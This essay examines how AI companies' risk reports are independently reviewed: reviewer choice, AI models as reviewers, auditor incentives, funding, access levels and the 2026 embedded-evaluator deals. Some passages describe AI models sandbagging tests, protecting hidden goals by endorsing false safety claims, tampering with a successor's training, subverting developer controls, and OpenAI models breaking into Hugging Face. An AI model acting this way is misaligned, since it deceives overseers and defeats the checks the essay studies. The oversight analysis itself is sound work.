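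If AI safety review follows the same pattern as journal review, reviewers picked by a company will find about as many flaws as other reviewers but will be more likely to approve the report. Readers should then take their objections as seriously as anyone else's but give less weight to their verdict. The bias could also be stronger than in journals, because an AI company may choose the reviewers by itself, while a journal editor decides which of the author's suggestions to use.

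Someone other than a company's management could choose the reviewers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from its management, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The Trust had not demanded one for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Which kind of organisation

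Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of organisation that could check whether a company follows its safety framework. They rated each on five criteria, three of which appear below. They did not rate independence, so the last column applies their general warnings about conflicts of interest to each kind.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of sensitive information | Possible threat to independence |
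|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | May sell the company other services |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium | May also test the company's models |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High | May advise the company |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low | Often small, so one large client matters a lot |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High | May have worked on the security they review |
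| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Legal privilege can keep their findings private |

No kind of organisation scores high on all three criteria. The evaluation firms understand the models best, but they had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025. The accounting firms have experience with compliance reviews but understand the models less well. Independence can also depend on the particular firm. Mandiant, one of the security firms on the list, belongs to Google, which competes with the other AI companies. The ratings are the judgement of a team that included at least one person from METR, and nobody has tested them against actual reviews.

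Combining firms fills some of the gaps. Homewood and colleagues suggest a Big Four firm for a minimal review, a Big Four firm and an evaluation firm for a more ambitious one, and a Big Four firm with subject experts for a comprehensive one. But sharing the work can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake, and each additional firm could leak information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

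These ratings apply to compliance reviews. For a risk report, where the main job is judging arguments about what a model can do, AI expertise should count for more and experience in checking procedures for less.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models can read a report in minutes for very little money, and they have become good at finding some kinds of error. In *FLAWS* (2025), the best model, GPT-5, identified 39% of the errors planted in scientific papers, even with ten guesses at each. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested eleven AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. The results aren't directly comparable, because the papers and errors differed.

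How well a reviewer performs depends heavily on the type of error. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system reported only 27% of the logical errors planted in 115 papers. It had recorded some of the others in its log but left them out of its review. Anyone using an AI reviewer should therefore read its log as well.

Different models partly make up for each other's mistakes. Litvak's eleven systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, whereas running the same model three times added nothing. But they also shared blind spots. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been

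0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

They would then have been expected to miss about 0.015 of the 100 errors, but they missed seven, all of them omissions. For instance, Litvak had deleted one paper's statements that the study was registered in advance and that it reported every measure, and no system flagged either omission. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, which partly explains the overlap. But human reviewers also find missing hazards the hardest to notice, so AI reviewers may be weakest at the task where a panel most needs help.

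False alarms are harder to count. One version of GPT-5.5 made about 70 comments per paper, and Litvak did not check how many were right. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also gave twelve AI reviewers clean copies of 30 papers, and most of the reviewers had false-alarm rates below 10%. Mathematics caused the most false alarms. But other AI models did most of the judging and may have accepted some of the reviewers' mistakes as correct.

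Zubeldia and colleagues also showed that results depend heavily on the choice of model. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Tools also helped. One system that had to fetch and read the cited papers found 47% of the misleading citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. An AI reviewer that sees only a company's risk report will have the same trouble checking claims against evidence outside the report.

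### When the model reviews its own maker

Using the company's own model as a reviewer is convenient and keeps secrets inside the company. According to The Next Web, Claude has already read and judged an incident that Anthropic redacted from the August report.

Suppose a report claims that Claude has no hidden goals, and Claude reviews the argument. Claude may well endorse the claim if it is true, but it may also endorse it if it is false, to protect those goals, so its approval is almost worthless as evidence. Its objections can still be useful, because people can check them.

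Even an honest model may share its maker's mistakes. Anthropic's automated monitor accepted Mythos 5's false belief that the internet was simulated. A model might also have learned to be lenient toward the company that trained it. Reviewers could test for this by giving it the same report under another company's name.

A competitor's model would have different biases, but using it could mean sending confidential material to the competitor. A model that anyone can download would avoid this, because the company could run it on its own computers while the reviewers wrote the instructions. The model would have to be strong, since the two small downloadable models that Zubeldia and colleagues tested found fewer than 3% of the planted errors.

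### A panel for one risk report

The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report makes a good example, because METR's review shows what there was to find. A panel for it might look like this:

| Member | Task |
|---|---|
| Chair, chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Pick the other members, collect their objections separately, and have someone check each one |
| AI evaluator | Test what Opus 4.6 can do, and ask whether AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it |
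| Survey specialist | Judge the survey's wording, answer options, choice of staff and follow-up |
| Records checker from an accounting firm | Trace every published figure to its source, including all 16 survey answers |
| Biologist | Judge whether AI could automate dangerous biology before it automates AI research |
| Cybersecurity researcher | Answer the same question about hacking |
| Committed critic | Write the best case that the risk is not very low, and defend it under questioning |
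| AI models from at least two developers | Look for contradictions, arithmetic mistakes and unsupported steps |

METR did the work of the AI evaluator and the survey specialist well. It also eventually caught the miscounted answer, which a records checker should find on the first day. The biologist and the cybersecurity researcher would add the most, because they could examine the step that METR could not. They and the AI evaluator should each write down their view of that step before discussing it.

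After the review, and before Anthropic ran its next survey, the critic and the company would agree in writing on what result would show that the risk was no longer very low.

The panel still has only one biologist, so everyone could miss a subtle mistake about biology. If Anthropic could add one more member, a second biologist working separately would probably help more than a second AI evaluator.

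## How payment and career interests affect reviewers

Even a well-chosen reviewer may go easy on a company in the hope of another contract or a job. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed pollution auditors' incentives and measured the effects (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

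### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory in the study normally hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. On paper, the rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

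In practice, a factory could shop around for an auditor who would report what it wanted. Before the experiment, auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories under the ordinary system paid 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a cursory look.

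In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator tested a reformed system. They took 473 factories and chose about half at random for a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
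- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of factories under the ordinary system. The auditors had reported only 7% of factories over the legal limit for airborne particles, while these back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors had also reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading would presumably choose one that passes without looking suspiciously low.

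The regression estimates for all the pollutants together imply these figures:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, but some auditors still cheated. Under the reformed system, 39% of the particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

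In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at factories under the reformed system. The reform changed how the same auditors reported rather than finding more honest ones. An AI company that picks reviewers with a good reputation therefore still needs to consider what it rewards them for.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the reformed audit system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator enforced the limit. The regulator rarely threatened to close factories that were slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of its actions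 against those at more than ten times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the ordinary system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### Which change made the difference

The experiment shows the effect of the whole package but not of any one part, because every reformed factory got random assignment, central payment, back-checks and a higher fee together. The sample was too small to test them separately.

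The evidence on individual parts of the reform is weaker. The bonuses started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, while reports under the ordinary system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, but they weren't randomised, so another change at the same time could be responsible. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also helped. After the colleges visited one of a firm's clients under the ordinary system, the firm reported more accurately on its clients under that system, perhaps because it realised that someone might check them too.

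Higher pay alone probably did little. The firms that worked under both systems earned the extra income but still misreported at the ordinary factories.

Each part also seems to depend on the others. If a factory pays into a central fund but still chooses its auditor, it can choose a lenient one. If the factory is assigned an auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor can't afford to do the measurements. If the auditor is paid more but faces no checks, they can keep the money without doing the measurements.

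Back-checks would be harder to do in AI safety, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe the way an engineer can measure the same chimney again. The nearest equivalent is to have a second team review the same risk report, but that team may miss the same flaws.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a reviewer expects $10 million in future fees from a company, and a harsh review would lower the chance of earning them by 10 percentage points. Leniency is then worth $1 million to the reviewer. If someone rechecks 20% of reviews and always recognises a lenient one, a penalty above $5 million removes the temptation, so the threat of losing the contract is enough. But if the second team recognises leniency only 30% of the time, the penalty has to exceed

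$1 million / (0.2 × 0.3) ≈ $16.7 million

which is more than the contract is worth. The figures are invented, but the weaker the rechecks are, the more it matters that the company can't decide who gets the next contract.

### Credit ratings before and after the borrower paid

Gujarat's auditors reported numbers they could measure. Rating agencies are more like AI safety reviewers, because both have to make judgements about the future. The agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts.

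Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors were still paying Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After it began charging borrowers, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The increase occurred only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the expected fees were higher or the borrower was weaker.

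That pattern is hard to explain by a general change in the economy. But it doesn't prove that the new ratings were wrong, since Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before.

Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies that support this. Strobl and Xia compared ratings from an agency paid by borrowers with ratings from one paid by investors, and found a wider gap when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings.

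### Bias that reviewers don't notice

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that they were inventing numbers. A reviewer of an AI risk report is more likely to face a question of judgement, such as whether the evidence supports calling a risk "very low", and can favour the client without noticing.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked people to value a fictional company, and gave some of them the role of auditor for its buyer or its seller. Everyone had the same information, but the valuations favoured the side each person worked for. This continued when the researchers asked for private estimates and rewarded accuracy, so the participants apparently believed their own biased figures. Penalties for lying would have little effect on a reviewer who sincerely believes a biased judgment.

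Bazerman and colleagues argued earlier that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results show that incentives can at least change what such auditors report. But much of the misreporting there was so crude that the results can't show whether incentives also correct unconscious bias.

A common remedy is for reviewers to disclose their conflicts of interest and leave readers to adjust. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this remedy with jars of coins. One person saw a jar from a distance and guessed its value with advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

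| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

The advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about their incentive. They may have felt that disclosure gave them permission to exaggerate, or that they had to exaggerate to make up for the guessers' distrust. The guessers did distrust the advice, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration, so they guessed higher when the incentive was disclosed than when it was kept secret.

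These were one-off exchanges in which the advisers had no reputation to protect. An organisation that publishes reviews for years has more to lose. The experiment is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but reviewers should still disclose conflicts of interest because doing so helps outsiders who want to investigate.

### Inspecting the reviewers

American law left companies paying their own auditors but gave a regulator, the PCAOB, the power to inspect those auditors. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries that refused to let its inspectors in. Both groups audited companies listed in the United States. The auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer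 signs of manipulating their earnings. The two groups had not differed in these ways before the inspections began.

Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, it is consistent with tentative evidence from the Gujarat back-checks that auditors do better work when someone may check it. Inspection hasn't solved the problem, since the PCAOB still finds audits every year in which the auditor gathered too little evidence. No comparable body inspects the reviewers of AI risk reports.

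### Journal reviewers have a different problem

Journals usually don't pay their reviewers, so an author can't take away a reviewer's income. This removes the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits. But a reviewer who spends ten hours and finds a fatal error usually gets the same reward as one who spends an hour and misses it. Low detection rates in medical journals may therefore reflect a lack of effort as well as skill.

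Payment alone may not improve reviews. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), Chetty, Saez and Sándor ran an experiment with 1,500 reviewers for the *Journal of Public Economics*, offering some of them $100 to submit a review within four weeks. The money made reviews faster but had little or no effect on their quality, which is unsurprising because reviewers were paid for speed.

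An AI company or a funder could pay reviewers for confirmed flaws. A flat bounty for each objection would encourage reviewers to pad their lists with missing words and false alarms, so someone independent would have to check the objections, and serious ones would have to earn more. Even then, a reviewer might neglect work that rarely earns a bounty, such as confirming that a safeguard works.

### Anthropic and Accenture

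AI companies have begun to pay outside evaluators on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, they will test models and safeguards and assess whether the models have dangerous goals. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

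*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly but thinks this is the wrong arrangement in the long run. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but says neither source exists yet.

Accenture has a conflict of interest beyond its fee. It is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. A finding that Claude is dangerous could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, even if a pooled fund paid for the review.

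After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited, since that income could tempt them to be lenient. Accenture's position is slightly different because it sells services built on Anthropic's product to other firms, but the temptation is similar.

In Accenture's defence, it is a huge firm that doesn't depend on any single client, and its reputation would suffer badly if it missed something important. But experience with auditors suggests that a firm's size isn't enough to make its reviews independent. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its revenue. The people who deal with a client, who in Accenture's case are at Faculty, may depend on that client far more than their firm does.

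Accenture also has an advantage over small evaluators because it already knows how businesses use AI in practice. Whether this advantage outweighs its conflict of interest depends partly on what its evaluators may see and report. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for such access and reporting.

### Nonprofits, donors and access

Some evaluators take no money from the companies they review, so a company that dislikes a review can't withhold a fee. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

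But the company can decline to invite METR back, and METR can't review confidential evidence without an invitation. The Gujarat reform changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them, while using a nonprofit like METR changes only who pays.

Donors may have interests of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, urges AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that many of the Forum's members don't meet that description. By his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies fund charities that support the evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do as much good as possible.

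Staff also move between these organisations. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were funded by a charity with ties to oil.

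METR's published conflict-of-interest policy partly addresses this concern. It requires METR to list the conflicts of everyone who works on an assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the result materially less. Bak-Coleman accepts this demanding test as the right one, but thinks many evaluators would fail it.

The policy has two gaps. First, the passage he quotes covers only the staff who work on an assessment, but his main complaint is about who funds the whole organisation. Second, METR answers the question about itself. It could partly close this gap by publishing the list with each review, so that readers could answer the question themselves.

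Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil companies is less convincing about the direction of the bias. Many of these donors support AI evaluation because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to want alarming reviews even though their investments give them a reason to want reassuring ones. These conflicting motives don't make the evaluators neutral, and a sceptic about AI risk may suspect them of favouring alarming conclusions. METR's record doesn't show which way any bias runs, because METR has severely criticised Anthropic's evidence while agreeing with Anthropic's main conclusions.

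He anticipates the objection that some donors have given their shares to charity and some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that public trust depends on the overall structure, not on individuals' motives. This is a fair point about whether the public will believe a review, but it is weaker evidence about whether the review is right.

### Looking for the next job

Cutting all ties with the companies would make skilled reviewers harder to find. In 2023, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* noted that people skilled in attacking AI models to find their weaknesses worked almost entirely in private AI labs. An evaluator that refused to hire from those labs would have had few candidates.

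Reviewers' future jobs may influence them more than their past ones. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies did, but they didn't inflate their ratings of other companies.

The prospect of a better job can also make people tougher. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues studied lawyers who brought accounting cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their results mostly fitted the idea that lawyers enforce the rules more aggressively to show future employers their skill.

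One likely reason for the difference is that the analysts went to the companies they had judged, while the lawyers typically went to law firms that valued experience with hard cases. This suggests that AI safety reviewers should have to wait before joining a company they have reviewed, but not before moving to other evaluators, universities or government. Reviewers would probably want compensation for the wait, since AI companies pay so well.

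### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on a company's employees, who have careers to protect. METR's reviews of Anthropic, for example, relied on calls and interviews with staff. Employees reveal far more corporate fraud than external auditors do.

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees can safely tell a reviewer. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. One of them had been in contact with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

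OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations in more detail.

The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.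 The researchers also warned that the affair had made their former colleagues more afraid to disagree openly.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. The accounts may be partly compatible, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule while helping a reviewer in good faith. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and it can't let every employee decide which ones to share.

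The dismissals could weaken future reviews even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Its employees now know that a colleague may have been fired over contact with a reviewer, but they don't know exactly what he did wrong, so the safest response is to say less. Before a review starts, the company and the reviewer could agree in writing what staff may discuss and whom they should ask about doubtful cases. The agreement could also bar the company from punishing anyone who follows it.

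### Four ways to pay for reviews

The schemes below differ in who can cut off the money and who picks the reviewer.

| Source of money | Who can withdraw it after a harsh review? | Who picks the reviewer? | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company under review | The company | The company | Future fees and other business |
| Donors to a nonprofit | The donors | The company, by granting or refusing access | Need for access; donors' beliefs and investments |
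| A fund that all the companies pay into | No single company, if payment is compulsory | The fund's managers, or each company if the rules allow | The industry's shared interests |
| A government | Politicians | A public agency | Political priorities and budget cuts |

A pooled fund would bring AI review closest to the Gujarat reform, but only if the fund's managers also assigned the reviewers. If Anthropic paid into a fund and then chose Accenture anyway, Accenture would still have a reason to please Anthropic. Payment would also have to be compulsory, or a company could leave the fund after a bad review.

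Random assignment would need some adjustment. Few teams can review an AI risk report, so the managers would have to draw from a short list and exclude any team with a serious conflict. They should probably also keep each team in place for more than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditing.

Government funding would remove the companies' control over the money. In 2023, Anthropic suggested that a central body such as NIST, the American standards agency, could run compulsory outside tests of advanced models. But a government may want reassuring reviews of companies it considers important to its economy or its military. A public reviewer's position can also change quickly, as it did at the PCAOB, which lost most of its board and part of its budget.

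Companies can improve the existing arrangement before any fund exists. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge borrowers in advance, which makes it harder for a borrower to withhold payment over a poor rating. Anthropic could likewise pay Accenture several years' fees up front and let its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether to renew the contract. That would reduce the fee's influence on Accenture, but not the influence of its other business with Claude.

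## What reviewers may see and publish

The AI company decides which documents, models and staff a reviewer can reach, which limits what even an honest, well-paid reviewer can find out. Its agreements also usually let it remove private information before the review comes out, so other people can check only some of the reviewer's findings.

### What each kind of access can establish

A reviewer who has only a company's public documents can check its reasoning but must trust its facts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments of AI relied on public information and publicly available products. These sources rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

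Reviewers with access to the model can run their own tests, but they may not know what the results mean. When METR tested OpenAI's o3, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that hides a dangerous ability can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks it. Reviewers have a better chance of telling the two apart if they can read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the hidden-aim experiment, the one team that could only exchange messages with the model was the only team that failed.

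Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally. The model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Tests of a finished model also provide no information about the company's precautions, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. The break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it.

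With internal records, reviewers can answer questions that they couldn't answer from the model or public documents. METR needed private details of Anthropic's staff survey to discover the miscounted answer. It also needed the private version of the August risk report to learn how close Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up was to two. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's wording.

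Staff can explain the records and mention ones the reviewer didn't know existed. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A reviewer limited to a fixed list of documents can answer their original questions but will have trouble finding better questions to ask.

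### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence each audit can support. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, auditors take less on trust and examine more of the company. Anthropic wrongly believed that some of its hacking tests ran without an internet connection. The last column of this table illustrates what a reviewer might be able to say if a company made that claim about its tests.

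| Level | What the reviewer depends on | What the reviewer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | If the company described this test accurately, it is offline |
| AAL-2 | More private information and less of the company's word, with a wider look at the company | We checked the logs for this test, and the company has a sound procedure for the others |
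| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems and procedures | We checked the test systems ourselves and found none online |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | None is online, and the company could not have hidden one from us |

AAL-1 matches best practice as of early 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for developers of advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

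The missing levels matter most if a company is dishonest. After its first review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that it had taken many answers on trust and that a developer could have gamed the process. An AAL-2 review would have a good chance of catching an honest mistake, such as Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner, but would be much less likely to catch a company that hid some of its records. None of the errors METR found in Anthropic's reports appears to have involved deception, so even AAL-2 would be a considerable improvement.

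METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic seems to have had roughly the depth of access that AAL-2 calls for, but it focused on one danger, the acceleration of AI research. A review can therefore deserve considerable confidence on one subject and none on another. A review's AAL also describes how confident the reviewer is entitled to be, so readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the reviewer as well.

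### From a veto to redactions

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research. Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information and, because the two organisations were still piloting the process, a general right of veto. It used neither, although the review called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR also had permission to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could at least have asked why if the review had never appeared.

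A second METR project that month had different terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The companies had no right to approve the published report, and they received a draft a week in advance only as a courtesy. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the project without the public finding out. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions.

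METR acknowledged that this arrangement affected its behaviour. Because it needs good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Most editors would cut such claims too, but presumably regardless of whether they flattered the companies.

In September, after details emerged of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the companies promised much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a statement quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good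 Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Both companies also supported evaluators' freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cites two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

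### The evaluators' conditions

The evaluators had set out their own terms on 18 September. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five demands:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. They should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
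2. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company should have a limited time to seek redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
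4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Several signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from these terms, most obviously from the promise of continued funding. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less to gain. The conditions are also strict enough to exclude some evaluators. Accenture, for example, sells services built on Claude and would struggle to meet the first condition.

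The letter calls for such conditions to become standard and gives as an example AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's published standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work. The Forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, among the standard's early adopters. A common standard should make reviews easier to compare, because an unusual restriction will stand out if everyone describes their terms in the same way.

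### The agreements of October and November

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. They can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This is close to the Forum's fifth condition. Anthropic can no longer veto publication, as Boero (2026) confirms in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require redactions.

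OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside groups. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. That may be useful to OpenAI, but readers should not count it as an independent verdict.

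The table compares the best-documented agreements with METR's two earlier projects.

| Review | Access | Staff and pay | Redaction and publication | What the reviewer can do in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, May 2026 | Private supplement to the risk report; answers from staff | METR takes no payment | Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the review | Say whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
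| METR's four-company pilot, May 2026 | Best internal models, raw chains of thought, other private information | METR takes no payment | Companies could redact private information or leave silently | Publish without approval and mention redactions that mattered |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Six METR staff; METR takes no payment | Anthropic can redact private information but has no veto | Say whether the findings depend on redacted evidence |
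| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Six staff for four months | OpenAI can seek redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | No payment; OpenAI approves the staff | OpenAI can seek redaction of private information; no results on internal-only models | Publish a list of refused requests; appeal to executives and a board committee |

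### What OpenAI's reviewers can't do

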